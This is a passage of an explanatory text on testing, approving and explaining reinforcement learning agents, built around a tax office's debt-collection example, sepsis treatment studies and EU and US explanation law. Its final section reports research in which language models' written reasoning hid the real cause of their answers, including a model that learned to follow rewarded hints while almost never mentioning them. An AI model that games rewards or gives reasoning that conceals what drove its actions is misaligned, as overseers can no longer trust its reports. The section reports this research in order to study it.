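| Reminder, then successful levy | 120 | 2.5 | 71 | 21,300 |
| Reminder, then failed levy | 80 | 2.5 | −19 | −3,800 |
| Reminder, then write-off | 200 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Early levy | 200 | 0 | 80 or −20 | 0 |

The total is 67,000, or 67 per account, which is the candidate's true value. The collectors averaged 58.4. The organisation can therefore see that the candidate is the better policy without trying it on anybody or knowing how likely debtors are to pay.

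This method worked because cases were short and 600 of the 1,000 records matched. Suppose instead that each case has ten decisions, and that at each one staff chose the candidate policy's action half the time. The chance that a whole record matches is ½ to the tenth power, or one in 1,024. An archive of 100,000 records would then contain about 98 usable ones, each with a weight of 1,024. From those, the office could estimate the share of debtors who end up paying in full to within about 10 percentage points either way.

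With 80 per cent agreement at each step, about 10,700 records would match. With 50 per cent agreement over 20 steps, the office would expect to find none. Old records can therefore test a policy that resembles current practice, but they provide little evidence about one that departs from it, and that departure is usually the reason for wanting a learning agent. If staff never took one of the candidate policy's actions, the office cannot estimate that action's effects from the records, however many it has.

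A common adjustment, *weighted importance sampling*, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns but introduces some bias in small samples. Another adjustment weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it, which helps when money arrives throughout a case but not when the only result comes at the end.

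### Models, and estimates that combine both

The office could instead use the records to build a model of how debtors respond, then calculate what the candidate policy would earn in that model. Every record contributes, so the estimate varies less from sample to sample. But the estimate relies on guesses about the effect of actions that staff rarely tried, which brings back offline learning's bias towards actions whose value is overestimated.

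A *doubly robust* estimate starts with the model's prediction and corrects it using importance weights. Suppose every late account gets a levy, so that only the first decision varies, and the model predicts an average return of 60 from reminders when the true average is 67. The method adds 1.25 times the gap between the actual return and 60 for each file where the collector sent a reminder, and nothing for files where the collector levied. Four files in five contain a reminder, so the average correction is 0.8 × 1.25 × 7 = 7 and the estimate is 67.

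*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of statistical problems in deploying such systems, notes that a doubly robust estimate approaches the right answer if either the model or the weights are correct. Most results of this kind assume that the behaviour policy is known. Human collectors don't record how likely they were to choose a levy, so the office has to estimate that too.

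### Reasons missing from the file

All these methods assume that the file contains everything that influenced both the collector's choice and the outcome. Rawat notes that "off-policy" means only that two policies differ. Treating the result as an estimate of what the new policy would cause requires further assumptions, which the records cannot confirm.

Collectors who telephone debtors first and don't record the call can cause the office to overvalue the candidate. Suppose half of debtors are willing to pay. A reminder works on 80 per cent of the willing and 20 per cent of the unwilling, which gives the usual average of 50. Collectors send reminders to 90 per cent of people who sound willing but only 30 per cent of the rest. Three-quarters of the reminders then go to willing people, so reminders appear to succeed 65 per cent of the time. If late levies work equally well on both groups, the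 office will value the candidate at 76.6 instead of 67.

More records would only make the office more confident in the wrong figure. If collectors instead reserve reminders for people who have nothing to seize, the error is reversed, and reminders will look less effective than they are.

### The AI Clinician

The most closely argued example comes from medicine. Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented an agent that had learned doses from hospital records.

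*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an agent trained on data from 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. Its developers, Komorowski and colleagues, divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states. The agent chose among 25 dose combinations, made up of five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. Returns ranged from −100 to +100, and the goal was for the patient to be alive after 90 days. The developers estimated the transition probabilities from the records and solved the resulting Markov decision process exactly, so the uncertainty lay in evaluating the policy.

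They claimed that the agent's choices had a reliably higher value than the clinicians' under off-policy evaluation. They also claimed that, in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors had happened to give the doses the agent would have chosen. Imperial College London announced the work under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* and said that the team planned to try it in British hospitals.

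A few months before Komorowski's paper came out, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how both kinds of evidence can mislead. Komorowski and two of his co-authors helped write it, so the warning came partly from inside the project. Gottesman and colleagues trained a similar agent on data from 19,275 sepsis patients, with the same number of states and doses, and tried to evaluate it.

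- *Hardly any records matched.* Of 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had received every treatment the agent recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 blocks, against 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167.
- *Doing nothing scored best.* Under one form of weighted importance sampling, a policy of never giving either treatment appeared to beat every other. The only records that matched it came from patients who had needed neither.
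- *The model was too hopeful.* It valued the agent's policy at about 70. On their scale, a policy under which nobody died would score about 50 unless it also made stays much shorter.
- *Matching doses proved little.* Mortality was lowest where the doctor's dose matched the agent's, but the same pattern appeared for a random policy and for one that never treated anybody. Very sick patients get large doses and often die, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to agree with the doctors whose patients live.

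The second claim for the AI Clinician may still be true, but the last finding makes it weak evidence for the policy, because the same claim could be made for a plainly bad one.

The learned treatment also depended on arbitrary choices. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment decisions. In another test, an agent whose only available treatment was a ventilator used it far too often, because it had no other way to help the very sick. A tax agent whose only strong action is a levy might likewise impose too many levies.

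In early 2019, Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician, reporting that a "zero-drug" policy outscored the clinicians in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the zero-drug estimate rests on the healthiest patients alone and so should not be compared with the other policies' estimates. They added that the AI Clinician cannot be benefiting from the same flaw, because it recommends more vasopressor on average than doctors give. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a model of their own and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

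The reply does show that the AI Clinician is not a disguised zero-drug policy. But the method's tendency to judge a policy by an unusual set of patients is a general one, and a policy needn't recommend doing nothing to benefit from it. Two other parts of the defence are weaker than they look:

1. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of doctors had taken the recommended action. That keeps the agent away from treatments nobody uses. It doesn't produce many complete matches, because even 50 per cent agreement over 13 blocks would leave one record in about 8,000.
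2. Simulated patients treated under the clinicians' policy died at a rate of 22.47 per cent, almost exactly the real rate of 22.5. This tests the model on the treatments that doctors chose. The dispute is about the others.

Later work mostly shared these doubts. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) noted that other researchers had found that the methods used to justify learned policies also gave high values to zero-drug policies. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) omitted off-policy evaluation, partly because a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could score well. Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote in 2019 that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed prospective testing first.

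### Safety checks and bedside studies

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the same agent for specific hazards rather than overall performance. They defined four situations that experts considered dangerous, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated, and counted how often these occurred under each kind of decision-maker.

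Doctors had made one of these choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points. The original agent would have done so at 20,079. After the team added a penalty of 30 for each such choice and retrained the agent, the number fell to 18,929, which is 12 per cent fewer than the doctors made. A mask applied to each recommendation could have removed the rest.

Whether it should have is less clear. When blood pressure was very low, doctors had chosen the supposedly unsafe option 54 per cent of the time, and these patients tended to be less ill by other measures. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some of the doctors may have had good reasons that the database does not record. Still, counting specific errors is a sounder test than an overall score, because clinicians can examine and dispute each definition.

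The study's overall scores show why. Off-policy evaluation scored the original agent at 99.5, the retrained one at 90 and the doctors at 0. If survival still earned 100 and death −100, those scores would mean that almost no patients died under the original agent and about half died under the doctors. But fewer than a quarter of the patients in the 2018 data had died.

The AI Clinician has since been used in hospitals, though only for observation. The protocol in Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a first study in four intensive care units, meant to confirm that the software runs reliably on live data. The team showed the system's recommendations to off-duty doctors so that the recommendations could not affect care. A second study, described in Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to put the system on bedside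 computers. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists the questions for doctors, including whether they would intervene if the system gave the dose automatically. A copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, gives a planned enrolment of 64, a last update in February 2023 and a status of "unknown".

Neither study was designed to test whether patients survive more often. Eight years after the original claim, the evidence for a survival benefit still comes from the disputed records.

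A newer experiment suggests that even a good estimate of the policy's overall performance would not show how well it handles complex cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a different sepsis model on 6,928 past patients. The model scored better than the doctors overall, but in complex cases, where doctors most want help, its advantage disappeared and may have reversed.

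They then gave six complex written cases to 228 American critical care physicians and had a panel of five experts grade every possible treatment. Physicians who always followed the model's recommendation would have chosen a treatment rated optimal 31.8 per cent of the time. Those who saw it actually did so 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent for physicians without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, many moved to a neighbouring dose that was better. An organisation that plans to use an agent as an adviser therefore has to test the adviser and its staff together. (Written cases are also easier to think about than a ward at night.)

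### Simulators, shadow running and staged trials

An office that can't settle the question from its files has three further ways to test a policy before full use.

| Test | Who bears the risk | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nobody | Behaviour in rare or extreme situations | Whether real debtors behave like simulated ones |
| Shadow running | Nobody, as staff still decide | Faulty data feeds, forbidden choices, how often agent and staff disagree | What would have happened where they disagree |
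| Staged trial | A limited group of debtors | The effect on real payments | Rare harms and slow effects |

The Darmstadt heating agent beat the old rules in its simulator but then did worse at the real plant. There had been a warning when engineers fitted the simulator to measurements, because several settings ended up at the edge of their allowed range. Lademann and colleagues take this as a sign of an unresolved mismatch or faulty measurements. If a simulator matches reality only when its settings are at their limits, it is probably missing something.

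Gazi and colleagues describe teams that build several simulators, each making different assumptions about how the next group of users will differ from the last. If the tax office's simulators assumed different success rates for reminders and the best policy differed between them, the office would at least know that it needed to measure the actual success rate.

In shadow running, the agent receives live accounts and records what it would do, while collectors carry on as before. This is inexpensive and catches many ordinary faults. But when the agent and the collector disagree, nobody carries out the agent's choice, so the office must still estimate its result through off-policy evaluation, though with more recent data.

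A staged trial assigns some accounts to the agent at random and compares their results with those of the rest. Random assignment keeps the telephone calls from biasing the comparison, because how willing a debtor sounded does not affect which group the account joins. In the running example, the office would need about 580 accounts in each group, a small trial for a tax authority, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 67 for reminding first and 60 for levying at once.

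Detecting rare harms requires far more accounts. If wrongful levies rose from one in 1,000 accounts to two in 1,000, the office would need about 23,500 accounts in each group to have the same chance of noticing. A trial sized to measure revenue could produce a favourable result even if the agent doubled the number of wrongful levies. The office should run the trial for longer or examine individual files, as an auditor would. It should also increase the agent's share of accounts in steps, deciding at each step whether to continue or stop.

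### When learning means experimenting on people

Once the office has approved the agent, it has to decide whether to let the agent keep learning. An agent that keeps learning will need to explore. Suppose 200,000 early accounts arrive in a year and the agent, which has learned to remind first, explores by acting at random on 5 per cent of them, or 10,000 accounts. With two actions to choose from, it still sends a reminder to half of these. The other 5,000 people are levied at first notice only so that the agent can learn, and about 2,500 of them would have paid after a reminder.

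Each exploratory levy costs the office only 7 in expected value, for a total of 35,000 out of 13.4 million, or about a quarter of 1 per cent. The people whose wages the office seized bear nearly all of the cost.

Organisations routinely vary how they treat people, and they test two versions of a letter without asking for consent. Whether US federal rules on human research apply depends largely on the purpose of the work. The rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so an office could argue that its work isn't research because it only wants to improve its own collections. A debtor would find that distinction unconvincing. A collector who levies an account by mistake has at least judged that it deserved a levy, whereas the agent imposes an exploratory levy even though it estimates that a reminder would be better for that case. The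 office seizes the money to learn something it can use in other cases, and this kind of purpose is why medical trials require consent.

Doctors who randomise patients also rely on being unsure which treatment is better. The office might be unsure too at the start, but not after several hundred accounts in each group. An ε-greedy agent with a fixed ε still goes on levying 5,000 people a year.

Restricting what the agent may try is more practical than asking for consent, which would solve little here. Few people would volunteer for a levy, those who did would be unlike the rest, and a debtor may not feel free to refuse an office that can take her wages. The agent could experiment with the wording and timing of reminders, where a poor choice does little damage. It could also experiment with leniency by sending reminders instead of levies to a random share of the people a collector had already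 decided to levy. With either experiment, nobody would be levied merely to produce data.

A serious argument against going further and banning exploration is that the office might never discover its mistakes. Suppose it levies everybody at first notice because it believes that reminders work only 30 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50. Since it sends no reminders, its records will never contain evidence against this belief, and retraining the agent on each year's files will produce the same policy. On 200,000 accounts, the mistake loses 1.4 million in value and causes 100,000 unnecessary levies every year. Reminding 580 of those people would probably have revealed it. The existing policy also affects people, and often the office has never tested it.

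Exploration also helps later evaluation if the office records the probability of each choice. Evaluators then know the behaviour policy exactly, and no unrecorded telephone call can have influenced a random draw. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, used this approach. Gazi and colleagues report that its designers kept the probability of sending a suggestion away from both 0 and 1, accepting somewhat worse advice in return for data that could improve the next version. This trade-off is easier to accept for walking suggestions than for levies.

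### Frozen, retrained or always learning

Organisations can control learning after approval in three main ways. A *frozen* policy stays the same until somebody replaces it. With *periodic retraining*, developers train a new version on recent records and the organisation approves it before use. In *continual learning*, the agent updates itself as results come in, without anyone approving each change.

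Freezing the policy makes approval simple, because the office uses the same policy that it tested, but debtors' behaviour changes. Reminding first is better only while reminders succeed more than about 39 per cent of the time, and in a deep recession they might not. A few hundred reminders would be enough to detect a fall from 50 per cent to below that threshold. They would not show whether levies had also become less successful, so even a frozen agent needs a small comparison group.

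HeartSteps is an example of the second approach. In its first deployment, the app sent suggestions at random with fixed probabilities, without any learning. Researchers used the results to design a learning algorithm for the second deployment, which served a different group, people with raised blood pressure. Between deployments, the team has removed suggestions that didn't work, added sensors and changed the reward. Retraining alone could not have made these changes, because they altered the problem the agent was solving. Gazi and colleagues stress that such changes require human oversight and offline analysis. They also note that clinical trial designers often have to fix the learning algorithm and its settings beforehand, because altering them midway would invalidate the results.

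Continual learning responds fastest but is the hardest to approve. The survey describes a tension between keeping old knowledge and absorbing new knowledge. An agent that adapts quickly to a recession may lose what it knew about ordinary years, a failure known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Replaying old records during training and limiting which weights can change both help, but the survey calls the field young and predicts that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

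It also reports that if the agent's model of rewards is too simple, its action probabilities may never settle, and repeated runs of the same algorithm in the same environment can produce different policies. This should worry anyone asked to approve a learning procedure instead of a policy. Two regional offices could install identical software, face identical debtors and treat them differently a year later, so testing one office's copy would reveal little about the other's.

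A weakness of both retraining and continual learning is that the agent's own decisions shape the data it later learns from. If it levies nearly everyone in one district at first notice, the files from that district will contain almost no one who paid after a reminder. A model that treats the absence of such payments as evidence that people there are unwilling to pay will recommend more early levies, and the next set of files will seem to support that recommendation.

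### Rules for approving change

Regulators have had to decide when a changed system needs new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each, though changes outside the plan may need one.

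The European Union's AI Act works in a similar way for systems it classes as high-risk. It requires a new assessment for a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. Providers of such systems must also eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, as in the district with no reminders. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and access to public benefits but does not name tax collection, so the office might have to adopt these standards voluntarily.

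The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out a broader approach for US banks in their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to monitor models in use, compare predictions with outcomes, validate material changes, and have people independent of the developers challenge each model's design. This approach depends on someone being able to tell when a model has changed. If an agent updates itself after every account, the bank would have to decide in advance how much change is material.

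A plan for the tax office's agent might allow retraining every three months, let reminder dates move between 7 and 30 days after the due date, and require each version to pass the same tests before use. A new action or a different reward would go back to the head of the office for approval. The plan also has to specify what each version is compared with. If the office accepts any version that levies up to 5 per cent more people than the last, levies could rise by 80 per cent in three years within that limit. Measuring the limit from the version originally approved would prevent this.

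### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often bring their evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, sketch one for a system that goes on learning. The traditional kind relies on predictions about how a system will behave, and these can fail once it has learned something new. Their version therefore has to support several claims:

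- The system is safe as currently configured.
- When it learns from a reward or a penalty, it can change its behaviour without creating a new hazard.
- If it can't do that, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The paper outlines what someone would have to prove and leaves the evidence for these claims to later work. The second claim is the hard one to prove, for the same reasons that a learning procedure is hard to approve. The paper suggests monitoring for early warnings instead of waiting for accidents. The tax office, for example, could track successful appeals each week. The paper also cautions that overly tight constraints may make a system less safe if they prevent it from learning to avoid a hazard.

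The heating plant could return to its old controller within minutes, but the tax office would find it harder to stop using its policy. If it suspends all levies, debtors are safe for a while, but some debts will expire. If it hands the files back to collectors, it needs enough collectors to handle them, and they may be out of practice after a few years of automation.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs continue, well before deployment. How much this earlier timing matters depends on what the agent can affect during training. A tax agent that learns from archived files cannot harm a debtor until the office connects it to live accounts, so its safety case can wait until then. If it learns by acting on live accounts, the office needs the safety case before training starts.

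## Giving reasons for a learned decision

A safety case may persuade an auditor that the tax office's agent is good enough to use, but a woman whose wages the office has seized wants to know why it seized hers. The office could give her three kinds of answer, all of which are called explanations.

| Kind of explanation | Question | Possible answer to her |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What led the program to this choice? | It valued a levy on an account like hers at 40 and a write-off at 0 |
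| Justification | What entitled the office to do it? | The debt was overdue, a reminder had gone unanswered and no appeal was pending |
| Grounds for contesting it | What could she dispute? | Her file shows no appeal, and the office would have waited if it had shown one |

If she had appealed and her letter was still in the post room, the cause would be the same, but the justification would fail. The last answer would be the most useful to her, because she would know from it to send proof of her appeal.

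The office may also have a sound justification without knowing why the agent chose her from the thousands of debtors it could lawfully levy. In many countries this matters legally, because officials must not use their powers for irrelevant reasons, such as a grudge.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In its SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court called this a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it (CJEU, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman who was then refused a loan. It argued that only its customers made decisions. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated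 decision if the score plays a determining role. In this case, banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low.

A tax agent that only recommends levies might therefore also fall under Article 22 if collectors confirm nearly all its recommendations. But SCHUFA passed its scores to other companies, so a court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies when one office both makes the recommendation and acts on it.

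Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A tax office would normally need the legal exception, and the authorising law must include suitable safeguards.

Where such a decision is allowed, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The court found that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must still provide an explanation when the system is complex, but it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

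The ruling thus requires an explanation of what caused the decision, in a form that helps the person contest it. The words "actually applied" exclude a plausible explanation invented afterwards. Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman that it weighted certain data about her equally, and according to the court in Vienna, the information it disclosed suggested that her credit was good. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of any difference between that result and the one the phone company had relied on.

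A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just because its method is a trade secret. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must show the protected material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This would matter to a tax office that bought its agent from a supplier.

National law can restrict these rights for certain public purposes, including taxation. The GDPR may also change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that a proposal to amend it was still going through the legislative process.

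The office's duty to show that its decision was right usually comes from administrative law; Article 15 does not impose it. For the EU's own institutions, the duty is in Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which obliges them to give reasons for their decisions.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk system to make a decision. It covers both fully automated decisions and those a person makes based on the system's output. The explanation must describe the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows that recent amendments left the article's wording unchanged.

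People probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry, gave its start date as 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that a later law, the AI Omnibus, kept August 2026 as the general start date but moved the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act to 2 December 2027. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not name Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so on paper the right already applies. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk do not take effect until December 2027. For systems that public authorities already use on that date, the deadline for compliance can be as late as 2 August 2030.

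Even then, it would probably not help the woman whose wages the office seized, because tax collection is not on the list. In an opinion piece, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited effect, since it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, calls for explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

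In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does not accept "you failed to reach the qualifying score" as a reason. The official commentary says that the reasons must be factors the lender considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can therefore give "length of employment" as a reason without stating how many years would have been enough.

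### A forecast in place of a reason

These laws suit a scoring model, in which facts about a person raise or lower a score. A reinforcement learner instead compares the estimated values of the actions it could take. In the tax example, the agent sends a reminder because a reminder is worth 67 and a levy 60. Both numbers are forecasts of what the office will eventually get from accounts in the same state, not facts about the debtor's conduct.

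The reminder itself contributes 49 of the 67, and the levy the office can impose later contributes the other 18. Without those 18, the agent would levy at once. If a debtor asked why he got a letter instead of a levy, the office would have to answer that it sent the letter partly because it expects to be able to seize his wages next month.

The forecast also depends on how the office treats other people and what they might do. If the agent wrote off half of all late accounts at random, or if more than 39 per cent of late debtors appealed, the same debtor with the same file would face an immediate levy on his wages.

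Human collectors make forecasts too. A collector may levy early because she expects a debtor to move his money abroad, but she would normally point to something he had done, such as closing his bank account. He could dispute that claim, which he could hardly do with an average.

Sometimes chance, rather than the forecast, determines whom the agent levies. A limit on levies can make the agent choose at random among late debtors, and an exploring agent levies some early accounts at random. If the office ran explanation software on one of those files, it could still get a list of influential facts about the debtor, although the real cause was a random number.

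To give a true answer later, the office has to record the following at the time of each levy:

- the file as the agent received it, and the version of the policy in use
- the actions open to the agent, with its estimates for each
- the probability of each action, and whether a random draw decided the outcome

An agent that has kept learning since making a decision may now produce different estimates for the same file, so the office cannot reconstruct the original estimates by running the agent again.

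Not every decision needs this much explanation. Whittlestone and colleagues describe systems, such as one that adjusts a building's energy use, that may make too many small decisions for anyone to review, even afterwards. Hardly anyone will ask why a chiller ran slightly colder at noon, so a general account of the controller will usually be enough. A levy needs a fuller explanation because it is rarer and affects somebody in particular.

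### Taking the reward apart

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into parts that people can name and have the agent learn a separate value for each part. Anyone can then compare two actions part by part. For an early account at the tax office, the comparison is as follows:

| Part of the reward | Remind, then levy | Levy at once | Difference |
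|---|---|---|---|
| Money collected | 77 | 80 | −3 |
| Cost of reminders | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cost of levies | −9 | −20 | +11 |
| Total | 67 | 60 | +7 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues also look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the saving on levies is enough, because the 11 gained is more than the 4 lost elsewhere. The agent reminds debtors first because levies are expensive for the office, although this is predicted to bring in slightly less once later money is discounted. The debtor's hardship does not affect the choice.

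The values have to be learned together, so the method calculates every part for the action that is best overall. If each part were calculated for the action that is best for that part alone, the money part would be based on a levy after an unanswered reminder, while the cost part would be based on a write-off. A reminder would then appear to be worth 76, which no policy can achieve.

Reward decomposition is a good way to show managers and auditors what the agent is trading off, and it can reveal that the reward leaves out a consideration such as hardship. It works only if the reward has meaningful parts, which a reward of 1 for every closed account does not. Decomposition also does not show a debtor which facts in his file affected the decision.

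### Replacing the policy with a tree

A *decision tree* is a series of questions, such as "Is the account late?" and "Does the debtor have a job?", that ends in an action. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a tree to imitate a neural network:

1. The network shows which action it would take in a range of situations.
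2. The algorithm trains a tree on these examples, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
3. The tree acts for itself, and the network labels the new situations that this leads to.
4. The algorithm adds them to the examples and trains another tree.

The tree performed as well as the network in a version of the video game Pong and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Properties of the tree could also be proved, for instance that it would never lose a simplified form of Pong.

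An office can use such a tree to describe the network or to replace it. If the tree describes the network and agrees with it on 95 per cent of 10,000 decisions, 500 people will get an explanation that leads to a different action from the one the office took. The other explanations may also be wrong, since two policies can reach the same action for different reasons. If the tree replaces the network, the path through the tree shows exactly how each decision was made. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues for this approach and recommends models that people can read from the start.

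The tree may collect less money than the network. A tree with hundreds of branches is also hard to read as a whole, but a debtor needs only the path that applied to him. The office still has to defend each question on that path, such as one about his postcode.

### Influential facts and changed cases

*Feature attribution* divides the credit for an output among its inputs. Suppose, as before, that a levy on a late debtor is worth 60 if he has a steady job, 20 if he doesn't, and 40 on average. For a debtor with a steady job, an attribution method would credit the job with 20 of the 60, the amount above the average.

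A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the case that would have led to a different decision. If the office has no limit on levies, losing his job would not have helped this debtor, because a levy would still have been worth 20 and a write-off 0. The attribution correctly explains the estimate, but it misleads anyone who takes it as the reason for the decision. If the office limits levies to an average of 0.3 per account, the job does affect the decision. The best policy then levies everyone with a job and a random 20 per cent of the others, so losing his job would have cut his chance of a levy from 100 to 20 per cent.

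Attributions can also be unreliable guides to behaviour. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a screen that most influence a game-playing agent. They changed the games to test the explanations people draw from these maps, and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining what an agent does.

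Counterfactuals come closest to what the CJEU suggested might be enough, but several can be true at once, so the office has a good deal of choice about which to give. For example, a debtor might have avoided a levy if he had owed less, telephoned in March, or lived in another district, and the office may be tempted to mention only the telephone call. The court asked for the principles actually applied, so leaving out the district would be hard to defend.

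Counterfactual explanations are harder to produce for a sequence of decisions than for a single one. To see whether changing one fact in today's file would change the decision, the office only has to run the policy again. To find out what would have happened if the debtor had telephoned in March, it would have to predict every later step, including how he would have responded. Any advice he takes from the answer may no longer hold once the office retrains the agent.

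When a levy is exploratory, the accurate counterfactual explanation is that nothing different in the debtor's file would have changed the decision. This explanation is clear, but it also gives the debtor a strong ground for complaint.

### Do explanations help people?

Most user studies involve games. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the parts of the reward, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the people who saw both types of explanation understood the agent significantly better than the control group. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (2020), by Madumal, Miller and colleagues, reported better results with explanations that traced how an action would lead to the agent's goal in StarCraft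 II. The 120 participants became better at predicting what the agent would do.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* is closer to real work. It tested 86 intensive care doctors with recommendations from the AI Clinician, the agent that recommends sepsis treatment. The recommendations changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding a simple explanation had no further effect. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were also did not match how much the explanations influenced them, so asking staff whether they like an explanation is not a reliable way for an office to judge it.

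Explanations can also make people too trusting. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The programs were classifiers, not reinforcement learners, but a collector who reviews recommended levies is in much the same position as the study's participants.

According to the CJEU, the purpose of Article 15 is to let people challenge decisions, but none of these studies measured whether someone could successfully challenge a wrong one. A tax office could test this by putting known errors into sample files, giving people the explanations, and counting how many errors they find.

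*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) groups explanation methods by whether they explain a decision through its input features, particular states, the training data or the model. All four kinds of explanation address what caused the decision, so an ombudsman who wants to know whether the law allowed a levy still needs somebody to compare the case file with the law.

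### Reasons that a language model writes

An agent built on a language model can write text that looks much more like an official's reasons. Before it acts, it may write that the debtor has ignored three letters, has a steady income and has not appealed, so a levy is proportionate. This text can give a cause, a justification and facts the debtor can dispute, all in plain language.

A model's written reasoning may not be what drove its choice. The model chooses each next word based on the text so far, including its own reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the action. But other things in the file may also affect the action without being mentioned in the reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" to a new question, and the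 arguments they wrote for that answer almost never mentioned the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model in settings where following hints to wrong answers earned reward. It learned to follow them nearly every time, but in most of these settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

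These results show that a fluent and relevant argument is weak evidence of what caused the answer. The percentages come from tests using planted hints and models from early 2025, so they do not measure how often a tax agent's stated reasons would be false.

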